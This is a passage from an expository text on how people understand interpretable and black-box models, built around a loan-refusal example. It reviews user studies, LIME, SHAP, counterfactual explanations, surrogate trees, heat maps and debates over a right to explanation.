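The loan officer does the first task when applying the tree to Ana. The second is closer to what Ana needs, and participants made about five times as many mistakes on it. They were much better at finding a class than Slack's participants were at running a tree, but they also had more experience with computing, and their trees were modest in size and dealt with a familiar subject, animals.

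How quickly people answered a question depended most on how far down the tree they had to read. Having more leaves also slowed them down, but less consistently, and it mattered little when the answer was near the top. But when respondents rated whole trees, their average ratings correlated more strongly with the number of leaves (0.97 across eleven trees) than with depth (0.57). So a tree may look difficult because it is large and still give Ana a quick answer if her path is short.

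As a tree grows, people slow down before they become less accurate. In the animal survey, the effects of tree size on correctness were too small to be certain. Slack and colleagues describe a similar result by Lage and colleagues, who ran six studies with 900 people on decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. More complex rules took longer to use but did not clearly lead to more errors. But if bank officers have only two minutes per application, needing more time could itself lead to mistakes.

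Respondents also compared pairs of drawings on a scale from −3 to 3. On average, they preferred a diagram to the same tree in plain text by 2.31 points, four leaves to ten by 1.92, meaningful names to meaningless ones by 1.54, and a tidy layout with the shorter branches on the left by only 0.56. These ratings are opinions, and the survey had already made respondents familiar with the diagram style they preferred. But Piltaver and colleagues also found that people took longer and made more mistakes when they checked negative statements, so a bank that wrote "you have not been in your job for at least two years" would make its tree harder to use.

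A diagram may not be the best way to present a decision tree's rules. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues tested business students who had never used decision tables, trees or rules. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the students classified cases, checked statements and judged whether two models were equivalent, and the results favoured decision tables in which every case matches exactly one entry. Ana's bank could print its four-question tree as such a table without changing any decisions.

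Developers could also choose trees by how well people are likely to understand them. *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension* describes experiments in which people learned to use trees to identify patients who needed further tests for cancer. The researchers used the results to train a model that predicts how well people will understand a tree. When they used it to choose trees for data on Crohn's disease, a bowel condition, people understood the trees better and classified more patients correctly.

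### Ratings of five kinds of model

Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, compared all the families in the usual ranking. They trained five models to detect heart disease from 303 patient records with 13 inputs each, and five more to detect brain tumours in 3,762 scans. They showed medical students a picture of how each model had reached a particular prediction. One hundred students rated the heart models and 101 rated the brain models, on a scale from 1 to 7. The students did not see how accurate the models were.

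| Model | Heart records, correct (%) | Heart, median rating | Brain scans, correct (%) | Brain, median rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 63.4 | 4 | 44.5 | 3 |
| Decision tree | 73.9 | 6 | 58.0 | 4 |
| Support vector machine | 82.3 | 3.5 | 65.7 | 3 |
| Random forest | 77.5 | 5 | 66.0 | 4 |
| Deep network | 84.4 | 2 | 89.5 | 2 |

The ratings form three groups instead of the smooth slope in the usual charts. Trees and forests were rated highest, linear regression and the support vector machine were level in the middle, and the deep network was rated lowest. *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!* (Wanner, Herm and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study by the same team, used four other tasks and also found that ratings did not fall steadily as accuracy rose.

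What the students saw explains much of this. Herm and colleagues did not show them all 100 trees in the forest, and suggest this is why it did as well as a single tree. Students who had to follow all 100 would probably have rated it lower. The deep network came with no explanation, so its low rating was almost inevitable.

The support vector machine's rating is the hardest to interpret. It tied with linear regression, which Herm and colleagues attribute to both models offering a weight for each input. But their support vector machine used an RBF kernel, so it had no such weights. A picture of weights could only have approximated how it reached its decisions, so a student could have found the picture reasonably clear and still been misled about the machine. The tie is therefore weak evidence that people understand kernel machines as well as linear models.

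On the heart records, only linear regression was significantly less accurate than the other models, so the ten-point accuracy gap between the tree and the network may be partly chance. On the scans, the network was far more accurate than the other models, but those models performed poorly. A program that always answered "no tumour" would have been right on 55 per cent of the scans. Linear regression was less accurate than that, and the tree was barely more accurate, though the students still gave the tree's picture a 4.

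In a second experiment, 98 students rated ways of explaining the deep network's decisions on the scans. The network got a 2 with no explanation and a 6 when the picture highlighted the area that had led to the decision, the same as the decision tree for heart disease. Showing similar scans with their results also got a 6, while a general picture of the areas the network relied on got a 3. Herm and colleagues looked for the explanations students preferred, whether or not these correctly explained the model. They say that they measured perception and only assume it goes together with understanding.

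### Predicting a model without reading it

People may not need to read a model to understand it, if understanding means being able to predict what it will do. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested this with two public-policy tasks. One was to identify Portuguese students at risk of failing so that their school could give them extra help. The other was to estimate house values in King County, Washington, so that the tax office could decide which homes to inspect. They used two readable and two opaque kinds of model, and showed some participants SHAP explanations of the opaque ones.

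Bell and colleagues showed participants the details of a student or a house and asked them to predict the model's output. Participants also had to name the input that mattered most to a given output. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between readable and opaque models, and the best average scores on both tasks came from people working with opaque ones. Each group provided only 160 observations, so the researchers could have missed a real difference of a few percentage points. They would have been less likely to miss a gap as wide as the one between trees and networks in Slack's experiment.

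The two experiments tested different kinds of understanding. Slack and colleagues removed all meaning from the inputs, so participants could answer only by following the model. When the inputs have meaning, people can guess. Anyone who reads that a student has poor grades and many absences can guess that a sensible model of any kind will flag them. Bell and colleagues accept this and define what they measured as knowing what a model does rather than how it works. That may be enough for a head teacher who wants to know roughly which students the system will pick out, but Ana needs to know what happens near the decision boundary, where a sensible guess is least reliable.

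The experiment also showed that trees can mislead people about which input matters most. When asked, people often picked the one at the top of the diagram, even when it was not the most important and despite detailed instructions. Ana could easily make the same mistake with the bank's tree. It starts with income, although an equivalent tree could have started with debts, and her debts are the only fact that appears in both sufficient reasons for her refusal.

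### Small models and stand-in readers

People's failures with small models are better evidence about large models than their successes are. If people cannot tell how a change affects a network with three hidden units, there is no reason to expect them to do it by hand for a network with millions. But success with an 11-leaf tree does not show that people could use one with a hundred leaves. Piltaver and colleagues caution against applying their results to large trees. None of the trees they tested had an average rating as bad as "difficult to comprehend", so their experiment did not find the size at which trees stop being readable.

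Results from students may not hold for other readers. In the animal survey, students checked statements as well as experts in data mining did. But when asked what would have to change, the experts were right 96 per cent of the time and the students 83 per cent. When asked to find an unusual property, the experts were right 89 per cent of the time and the students 64 per cent. These students had taken an introductory course in the subject, so applicants who have never seen a decision tree might do even worse. Herm and colleagues chose medical students because experienced health workers can have strong views about medical AI, but those workers are the people who would use the system. The students were also seeing most of the models for the first time, and practice might have changed their ratings.

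People recruited online are closer to Ana, because most have no training in machine learning. But they were paid a few dollars to work with meaningless letters or other people's houses, while Ana knows her own figures and has a reason to spend time on them. On the other hand, Slack and colleagues admitted only people who had finished high school, and many loan applicants have not. The 77 per cent figure for trees could therefore be too high or too low for applicants. The comparison between models is more reliable, because every participant tried all three.

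### Catching a model's mistakes

The loan officer's job is to notice when the model is wrong. One might expect readable models to help, since Rudin's engineers in New York found errors in their records partly because they could read their models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018).

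Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some used a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others used one with eight. Half of each group could see the model's weights, such as 350,000 dollars for each bathroom, and the other half saw only the prediction. The two models gave the same prediction as each other for nearly every apartment, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

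In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict. They did not follow it more closely than people followed the eight-input model with hidden weights, although they reported slightly more confidence in it. On ordinary apartments, people with any of the models did better than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying the model's predictions.

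The experiment also included an apartment invented to make the model fail, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added more than a million dollars for the bathrooms alone, so its price was far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this error less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

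In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned that there would be a model. The researchers then measured how far they moved towards its prediction:

weight of advice = change in the person's estimate ÷ distance from the first estimate to the model's prediction

Weight of advice measures how far people move from their first estimate toward a model's prediction. Someone who first says 800,000 dollars, sees a prediction of a million and settles on 900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. People's weight of advice was about the same for the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input one. This time, seeing the model's weights did not make people worse at correcting its error on the trap.

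The earlier failures had two possible causes. People who saw the weights may have overlooked the odd combination of rooms because they had so many numbers to read, or they may have worked out the model's high price themselves and then stayed close to it. The fourth experiment removed the step in which people guessed the model's prediction, yet those who saw the weights still did worse. When a message warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, everyone's estimates improved and the gap disappeared. This points to overload as the main cause. Overload could also explain why people who saw all eight weights made the worst predictions in the first two experiments.

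An officer at Ana's bank might concentrate so much on the weights that they overlook a mistyped debt of 120 thousand. A warning about unusual figures might help more than the weights would. The experiments covered only one task, members of the public and linear models, so they do not show that a small tree would distract people in the same way. The visible weights did help the researchers, who designed their trap after seeing that the model gave bathrooms too much weight. An engineer at the bank could find the same kind of fault before the model handled any applications, whereas an officer would have to notice it during a working day.

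### Confidence and better decisions

The bank wants its officers to rely on the model appropriately, following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. An explanation that only makes the model more convincing would make officers more likely to follow it in both cases. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports an experiment with explanations from a conversational assistant. Participants were generally more confident after seeing the AI's advice and explanations, but those who trusted the system more did not rely on it more appropriately. Those who did better on a test of how the system used its inputs made better decisions with it. This does not prove that understanding caused the better decisions, because more capable people might do well on both. Still, the results suggest that a bank would learn more by testing its officers' understanding of the model than by asking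 whether they trust it.

Bell and colleagues cite earlier research with a similar result, in which explanations raised people's confidence but made a negligible difference to their final decisions. They also describe a workplace where employees preferred a system whose explanations made no sense to them to one with none. A loan officer's satisfaction with an explanation is therefore poor evidence that it works.

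Other results are more encouraging. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), cited in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), concluded that explanations can reduce overreliance, the habit of following advice even when it is wrong. Research cited in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reached the same conclusion about "cognitive forcing", which means designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its advice. A simple version is to ask for an officer's own decision first, much as in the third apartment experiment. This would suit some officers less well than others, because people can also overrate their own judgement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a study in which this illusion of competence hindered appropriate reliance. An officer too confident in a first impression of Ana could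 overrule the model when it was right.

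## Explanations added to an opaque model after training

Some of the explanations in these experiments came from programs that developers run on a trained model. Most of these programs feed the model altered or invented cases and build an explanation from its outputs. A bank can therefore keep an opaque model and still give Ana a reason for refusing her.

These methods are easier to check on a model whose workings are known, and the bank's two-unit network is small enough to write out in full. Its score is max(0, 0.1 × income − 0.1 × debts) − max(0, 0.2 × debts − 0.5 × years). For people close to Ana, who scores −0.3, this simplifies to 0.1 × income − 0.3 × debts + 0.5 × years. A faithful account of how small changes affect her score must therefore agree with the weights 0.1, −0.3 and 0.5.

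### LIME

A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply around one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, use this idea in a method called LIME. The program makes thousands of altered copies of the case. It deletes words from a text, greys out patches of an image or changes the numbers in a row of data, then runs each copy through the opaque model. Each copy gets a closeness weight, exp(−distance² ÷ σ²), where the developer sets the width σ. The program then looks for the linear model that minimises

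sum over all copies of closeness × (opaque model's output − linear model's output)²

while using no more than a fixed number of inputs. The weights of this linear model are the explanation.

LIME recovers the weights 0.1, −0.3 and 0.5 exactly if all of Ana's copies stay close to her, but it may not with a larger width. Suppose the program changed only her time in the job and gave equal weight to copies with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 years. The network would score them −0.3, 0.7, 1.6, 1.6 and 1.6, because further years add nothing once the second part of the score reaches zero. The best straight line through these points rises by about 0.24 a year, less than half the true effect for Ana. It also gives Ana a score of 0.1, which would mean approval. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the line fits the copies and showing the result to the user. The program also picks its copies at random,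 which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies as a source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on readable models that used at most ten words to judge a product review, so they knew which words mattered. On average, LIME listed over 90 per cent of those words. The result does not show whether LIME measured the words' effects correctly.

LIME also exposed a serious fault in a support vector machine with an RBF kernel that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The machine correctly classified 94 per cent of the posts left out of training, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. Of the training posts containing this word, 99 per cent were in the atheism group. The machine correctly classified only 57 per cent of newly collected web pages. A version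 trained without many of these misleading words correctly classified 69 per cent of those pages, although it had done worse on the original posts.

In another test, 27 graduate students judged a classifier that told wolves from huskies. The researchers had trained it on 20 photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The researchers introduced this crude fault deliberately, so the test is better evidence that LIME can reveal a gross error than that it describes a subtle model accurately.

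### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's weighting rested on rules of thumb. Their method, SHAP, uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between Ana's score and a baseline, usually the model's average output. The program reveals Ana's inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the score. An input's SHAP value is its average change over every possible order:

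SHAP value of input i = sum over all sets S of other inputs of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

In this formula, n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set S, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only those inputs are known.

Suppose Ana's income stays at 28, and the baseline is a customer with the same income who owes 6 thousand and has four years in the job. The network gives these scores:

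| Debts | Years in job | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (baseline) | 4 (baseline) | 2.2 |
| 12 (Ana) | 4 (baseline) | 1.2 |
| 6 (baseline) | 1 (Ana) | 1.5 |
| 12 (Ana) | 1 (Ana) | −0.3 |

If the program reveals Ana's debts first, they change the score by −1.0. If it reveals her time in the job first, her debts then change the score by −1.8. The SHAP value for her debts is the average of the two, −1.4. The same method gives −1.1 for her time in the job, and the two values add up to the whole drop from 2.2 to −0.3.

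Lundberg and Lee prove that only one set of scores can have all three of these properties: the scores add up to the gap between the output and the baseline, a missing input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. But these properties do not determine the baseline. If the comparison customer owed 10 thousand and had six years in the job, the SHAP values would be −0.4 for debts and −1.7 for years in the job. The main reason given to Ana would change from her debts to her time in the job, even though neither she nor the network had changed. The values therefore mean little to her unless the bank also tells her the baseline.

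SHAP values also don't show what would happen if she changed something. Lundberg and Lee asked people to explain a simple sickness score, which was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both and 0 for a patient with neither. Their answers agreed more closely with SHAP than with LIME or another method. For a patient with both symptoms, SHAP gives each symptom a value of +1, but curing just one would raise the score from 2 to 5.

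The number of sets doubles with each extra input, so for most models the program examines only a sample of them. Seet and colleagues note that a faster method, TreeSHAP, computes exact values for single trees, forests and boosted trees, while deep networks need approximations. TreeSHAP can do this for forests because it explains the sum or average of the trees' outputs, whereas the proof that exact values are hard to compute for forests concerned trees that vote.

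### Counterfactual search

Ana may care less about how much her debts counted than about what would have got her approved. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, search for this directly. Training keeps the past loans fixed and adjusts the model's weights, whereas their search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the applicant. It looks for an altered applicant who minimises

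λ × (altered applicant's score − target score)² + distance from the real applicant

The program raises λ until the altered applicant's score is close enough to the target. It runs the search from several random starting points because a single search can get stuck. The different results can also give the applicant more than one option.

The distance measure determines which change counts as smallest. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each input by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely customers differ on it, and add up the results. Suppose this deviation is 8 for income, 5 for debts and 2 for years in the job. Ana could reach a target of zero by earning 3 thousand more (a distance of 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375), owing 1 thousand less (0.2) or waiting 0.6 years (0.3). The program would report the change with the smallest distance: "with debts of 11 thousand, you would have been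 approved". If the deviation for debts were 2, the distance for cutting them would be 0.5, and the program would report the extra time in the job instead. Adding up absolute changes tends to produce answers that alter only one or two inputs. Squaring the changes would spread small adjustments over all three, which would be harder for Ana to act on.

Wachter and colleagues tried the search on a network with 941 weights that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They asked what would have given each student an average prediction. When they measured distance by squared changes, without adjusting for how much each input varied, some answers were absurd, such as an earlier grade average of −1.6. With their preferred distance, one student would have received an average prediction with an exam score of 34 instead of 39. For both black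 students among the five examples, the answer included being white, which showed that the network's prediction depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race played no part, because it describes only one way to change the outcome.

### Surrogate trees

An engineer who wants an account of the whole network may train a readable model to imitate it, as developers have done by extracting rules from support vector machines. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, use a decision tree. Imitation trees usually run short of data, because each question divides the past cases and leaves few near the bottom. The paper's program generates more by estimating how the inputs vary among real customers, then creating hundreds or thousands of artificial applicants who meet the conditions on a given path, such as income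 below 30 and debts above 10. The program runs the opaque model on each one and uses the results to choose the next question by Gini impurity, as CART does.

Fidelity measures how well the tree reproduces the opaque model's decisions, not how often either is correct. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, trees imitating neural networks scored 0.956 on breast cancer data, 0.997 on skin disease and 0.842 on prostate cancer. CART scored slightly lower on all three. A tree with a fidelity of 0.842 gives a false account of some of the model's decisions. The program can also produce different trees from the same model. In one test, two extracted trees had the same question in only 67 per cent of corresponding positions, even when the program generated 20,000 cases for each question.

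Bastani and colleagues asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning to use two imitations of a forest that predicted diabetes. One was a tree with 31 questions and leaves, and the other was a list of if-then rules. The students did better overall with the tree, although it was much larger. On a question about which parts of the model applied to certain patients, 91 per cent answered correctly with the tree and 65 per cent with the list. The researchers also found that all four correct answers for the tree held for the forest itself, compared with three of the four for the list.

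The tree also showed that, among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the forest rated those with certain unrelated conditions, such as a nail infection, as low risk. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who might have advised them on preventing diabetes. A hospital that relied on the forest might therefore stop offering preventive care to people who still needed it.

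### Heat maps

For images, feature attribution usually produces a heat map, which colours each pixel or patch by its score. The simplest method uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a pixel gets brighter. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many slightly noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a blank image to the real one. LIME hides patches instead of using gradients. When Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a network that had labelled an acoustic guitar as electric, the highlighted area included the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable. Rudin objects that a heat map shows which part of an image mattered but not how the network used it. In one example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog are nearly identical. Developers often publish only the map for the correct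 label, which hides this problem.

### When the methods disagree

Two methods can give Ana different main reasons even when both are calculated correctly. The gradient of the network's score is 0.1 for income, −0.3 for debts and 0.5 for years in her job, so the first method ranks her time in the job first. Another common method multiplies each gradient by the input's value, which gives 2.8, −3.6 and 0.5 and ranks her debts first. The first method describes the effect of one more unit of each input, and the second compares her inputs with zero. The first method's ranking also depends on the units. If the bank recorded time in months, the gradient for time would be about 0.04, and the method would rank it last.

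In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how often explanation methods conflict. They applied six methods (LIME, SHAP and four based on gradients) to models for tabular data, news articles and images. One dataset described 4,937 criminal defendants with seven inputs each, and another described 1,000 German loan applicants with twenty. For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data, possibly because it had more inputs to rank, and was at least as strong for networks as for logistic regression.

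For images, agreement between the methods depended on whether they scored patches or individual pixels. LIME and SHAP both scored patches, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. The correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score pixels, was 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often met such disagreements in their work. One described seeing a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. In a separate survey, participants compared conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. A bank that runs several methods could therefore send Ana whichever explanation it prefers.

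*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with a setting to control how much. This would spare the bank's engineers some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. Disagreement is also weak evidence that either method is faulty, since each may correctly measure something different. Testing whether an attribution is faithful requires comparing it with the model itself.

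### Misleading models and sanity checks

LIME and SHAP draw conclusions from a model's outputs for invented people, many of whom are implausible. For example, mixing inputs from different customers might create a 25-year-old who has been in a job for 30 years. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that a dishonest developer can exploit this by building a system that discriminates only when an applicant looks real. The methods then make discriminatory decisions appear fair. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) cites similar research in which developers manipulated counterfactuals. An auditor cannot assume that a model was built honestly, although these attacks do not show that the methods fail on models that were.

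In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on the network at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what it had learned and should greatly change a faithful map. Maps based on plain gradients changed as expected, but those from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed. The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels and looked for changes in the maps. They noted that some maps resemble the output of an edge detector, which needs no trained network. A method that fails these checks is a poor guide to the network's decisions, though a method may still be inaccurate even if it passes.

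### What attribution scores cannot guarantee

Some limits remain even when the sampling is good and the developers are honest. Imagine a model that uses only debts. It scores the baseline customer, who owes 6 thousand, at 2.2 and Ana, who owes 12 thousand, at −0.3. The SHAP value for her debts must then be −2.5. But between 6 and 12 thousand, the score might fall steadily, or it might drop below −0.3 and then start rising again before 12. A small cut in Ana's debts would raise her score in the first case and lower it in the second, but the SHAP value is the same in both.

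*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that give each input a score for its contribution to a model's output. The proofs cover methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, and for which the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations. For families of models as flexible as neural networks, these scores cannot guarantee better than random guessing on questions such as whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the output. This is a worst-case result, so the scores may still be a good guide to a particular model. The paper also suggests a simpler approach, which is to decide exactly what one wants to know and run the model on suitably altered inputs.

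SHAP values are much more informative when the model has a simple form. Günther and colleagues explain that in an additive model, each input's SHAP value depends on that input alone, and plotting the values for many people traces the model's own curve. SHAP is therefore most reliable for models that the bank could chart directly without it.

With other models, even a clear pattern can mislead. Günther and colleagues give an example from a boosted model that predicts heart disease. Among patients similar to one man, the SHAP values for age rose with age. But when the researchers increased only this man's age, his predicted risk fell, because the change also altered the SHAP values of his other inputs.

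### Rudin's argument and the replies

Rudin argues that institutions should not rely on post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions, because an explanation that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary, and one that is sometimes wrong cannot be trusted. An untrustworthy explanation also gives no reason to trust the model, and engineers have to check both the explanation and the model for faults.

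Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks that COMPAS probably is not linear and may not use race itself, so the journalists' finding may describe only their own approximation.

The argument is strong against surrogate trees, which try to describe every decision, but weaker against a statement that answers one narrow question exactly, such as "with debts of 11 thousand and the same income and time in the job, the network would have approved you".

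The bank, or an auditor with access to the network, can also easily check such a statement by entering 28, 11 and 1 and seeing whether the score reaches zero. Wachter and colleagues stress that counterfactuals need not describe a model's internal logic, so the bank does not have to explain millions of weights to a lay reader. Rerunning the network can also confirm the arithmetic behind a SHAP value, but Ana may still not learn what she wants to know from it.

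Rudin accepts that counterfactuals can help people get a different decision, but objects that the bank does not know which change would be easiest for the applicant. Ana might find it easier to increase her income than to reduce her debt, and she may not know this until she tries.

An explanation that is sometimes wrong can also be useful to someone who can test it. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that responded to the word "portable" on the image, which indicated the type of X-ray machine, not the patient's condition. Rudin says that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this. An engineer can remove a highlighted word from some images and see whether the predictions change. Ana cannot run such tests on the bank's network, so the argument against such explanations applies much more strongly to attributions sent to her than to those the engineer uses. Many things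 besides accuracy also affect whether explanations help people challenge decisions.

### Explanation cards

A true counterfactual can still mislead if the reader assumes it covers more than it does. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old who earns 50,000 dollars a year, has 4,000 in her account and is refused a loan. The bank tells her she needs 14,000. She plans to save 5,000 a year and reapply in two years. Her plan assumes that having more than 14,000 would also get her the loan, and that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and perhaps earning more. With an irregular model, either assumption could be wrong, and she cannot tell from the advice.

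They propose that whoever provides the explanation should attach a card stating which conclusions are safe. In their example, a model trained on German loan data refuses an applicant who has no savings, and the advice on the card is to open a savings account with 100 marks. The advice still holds if she saves more, as long as she does not open a checking account. Her housing and any other loans make no difference, but changes to her job or number of dependents might lead to another refusal. The card also states that applicants under 26.5 years old with similarly low savings and no checking account are refused for the same reason and get the same advice.

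Günther and colleagues support this with proofs that, for a very flexible family of models, a single counterfactual gives no general information about how the model behaves unless the same result also holds throughout some region around the applicant or around the suggested change. The proofs hold for a region of any size, but a tiny one would be useless to an applicant, so the card has to state the region's size.

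The bank can give Ana a useful card because, in its network, a higher income or more years in the job never lowers the score, and higher debts never raise it. The bank could promise to approve her with debts of 11 thousand or less if she still earned at least 28 thousand and had at least one year in the job. That promise leaves no room for her income to fall, because the search for the nearest counterfactual stops at the smallest change that gets her approved. If the bank advised her to cut her debts to 10 thousand instead, she would still be approved with an income as low as 25 thousand.

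No one has yet tested the idea with applicants, and Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work. Their loan card also described a decision tree, which is an easy case because a program can read the safe region directly from the questions on the path. The bank could have shown the applicant that path. For a large network, the bank would have to prove that the network would approve every applicant in the region, which in the worst case is as hard as checking a sufficient reason. Testing thousands of applicants from the region might reveal an exception, but finding none would not justify a guarantee.

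## What people refused by an automated system need from an explanation

The bank could truthfully tell Ana that its neural network would have approved her if her debts had been 11,000 euros. This would give her a target, but she still would not know whether the bank had recorded her debts correctly or whether it treats other applicants the same way. Refused applicants can have at least four aims, and information that serves one may be useless for another.

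| Aim | Ana's question | Information that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Why did the bank refuse me? | The facts that counted, the rule and the reasons for the rule |
| Recourse | What can I change? | A change she can make, and how long the advice will hold |
| Contestation | Was the refusal a mistake? | The figures the bank used, and any sign that the model is wrong about her |
| Judging fairness | Did the bank treat me properly? | The inputs the bank uses, and how it treats other people |

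Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish recourse from contestation by what a refused loan applicant believes. Someone who seeks recourse accepts that the bank was right to expect a default, and wants to change both the decision and her ability to repay. Someone who contests a refusal believes she would have repaid. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that the bank and the applicant cooperate in recourse but are adversaries in contestation, because the bank may not want applicants to find its errors.

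### Whether the bank owes Ana an explanation

What the bank owes her morally is a separate question from what the law requires. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases her argument for such a right on what she calls informed self-advocacy. This covers having a say in the rules, planning one's life to meet them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. People need these abilities most when dealing with institutions that have power over them and that they cannot realistically avoid.

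Vredenburgh's main example is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in the United States in 2012 and 2013. Every employer used a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him he had got the lowest score, "red". Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family, and Vredenburgh argues that a test score alone would not help them, because they would not know why the employer thought the test relevant and so could not say what was wrong with using it.

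A right also must not overburden those who have to honour it. Vredenburgh therefore asks decision-makers for a general account of their rules and the reasons for them, rather than a personal report for every applicant. Experts, similar to caseworkers in welfare offices, would help people use this account free of charge. A general account can be enough to expose a mistake. The Australian government once looked for welfare fraud by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over fortnights. After campaigners publicised the method, people with seasonal work could see why their debt notices were wrong.

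The proposal is weaker for opaque models. Vredenburgh would let institutions explain a complex model with simpler rules that are only approximately true of it, but if a surrogate tree is wrong about Ana, she could end up working toward the wrong goal. Vredenburgh accepts that some models are too complex to explain this way, and would rule out opaque procedures for some high-stakes decisions, when people would have no chance to learn how to meet the rules.

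Critics reply that proven accuracy matters more than explanation, especially in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. On this view, a hospital should test a model carefully on the task it will perform and not give up accuracy for a simpler one. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) answer the charge that preferring interpretable systems is a "lethal prejudice", and point out that clinicians may prefer such systems even to more accurate opaque ones.

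The argument that accuracy can justify an unexplained decision is weaker for loans than for medical diagnoses. A hospital can usually find out later whether a diagnosis was right, but a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its accuracy figures come mainly from people it approved. Even an accurate model will misjudge an applicant if someone has entered their debts incorrectly, and the applicant is the person most likely to notice the error.

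Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that critics hold machines to a higher standard than they hold people. A loan officer may decide in the first few seconds because of an applicant's clothes and later sincerely give a different reason, yet nobody asks for a record of the officer's brain activity. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but they think it should cover the short, selective kind of reasons people give one another, not the inner workings of a network. According to Young (2022), the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suspect that people accept unexplained human decisions because they wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide.

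Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation. A practical reason to hold algorithms to a higher standard is that the bank can rerun its network with one figure changed and see exactly what happens, whereas an officer who has already refused Ana cannot consider her application afresh. Zerilli and colleagues are right that Ana does not need the network's weights, but the way people usually explain their decisions is a poor reason to withhold a check that takes almost no effort.

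Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) go further in *No right to an explanation*, arguing that people usually have no right to an explanation, even of a specific bureaucratic decision. Other critics propose that independent bodies certify models as safe, as regulators do for medicines. Huang and Grote object that such solutions give the individual no role. Certification would also miss a mistake in one person's file. The case for showing Ana the figures the bank used is therefore stronger than the case for fully explaining the model to her.

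### Finding a change that Ana can make

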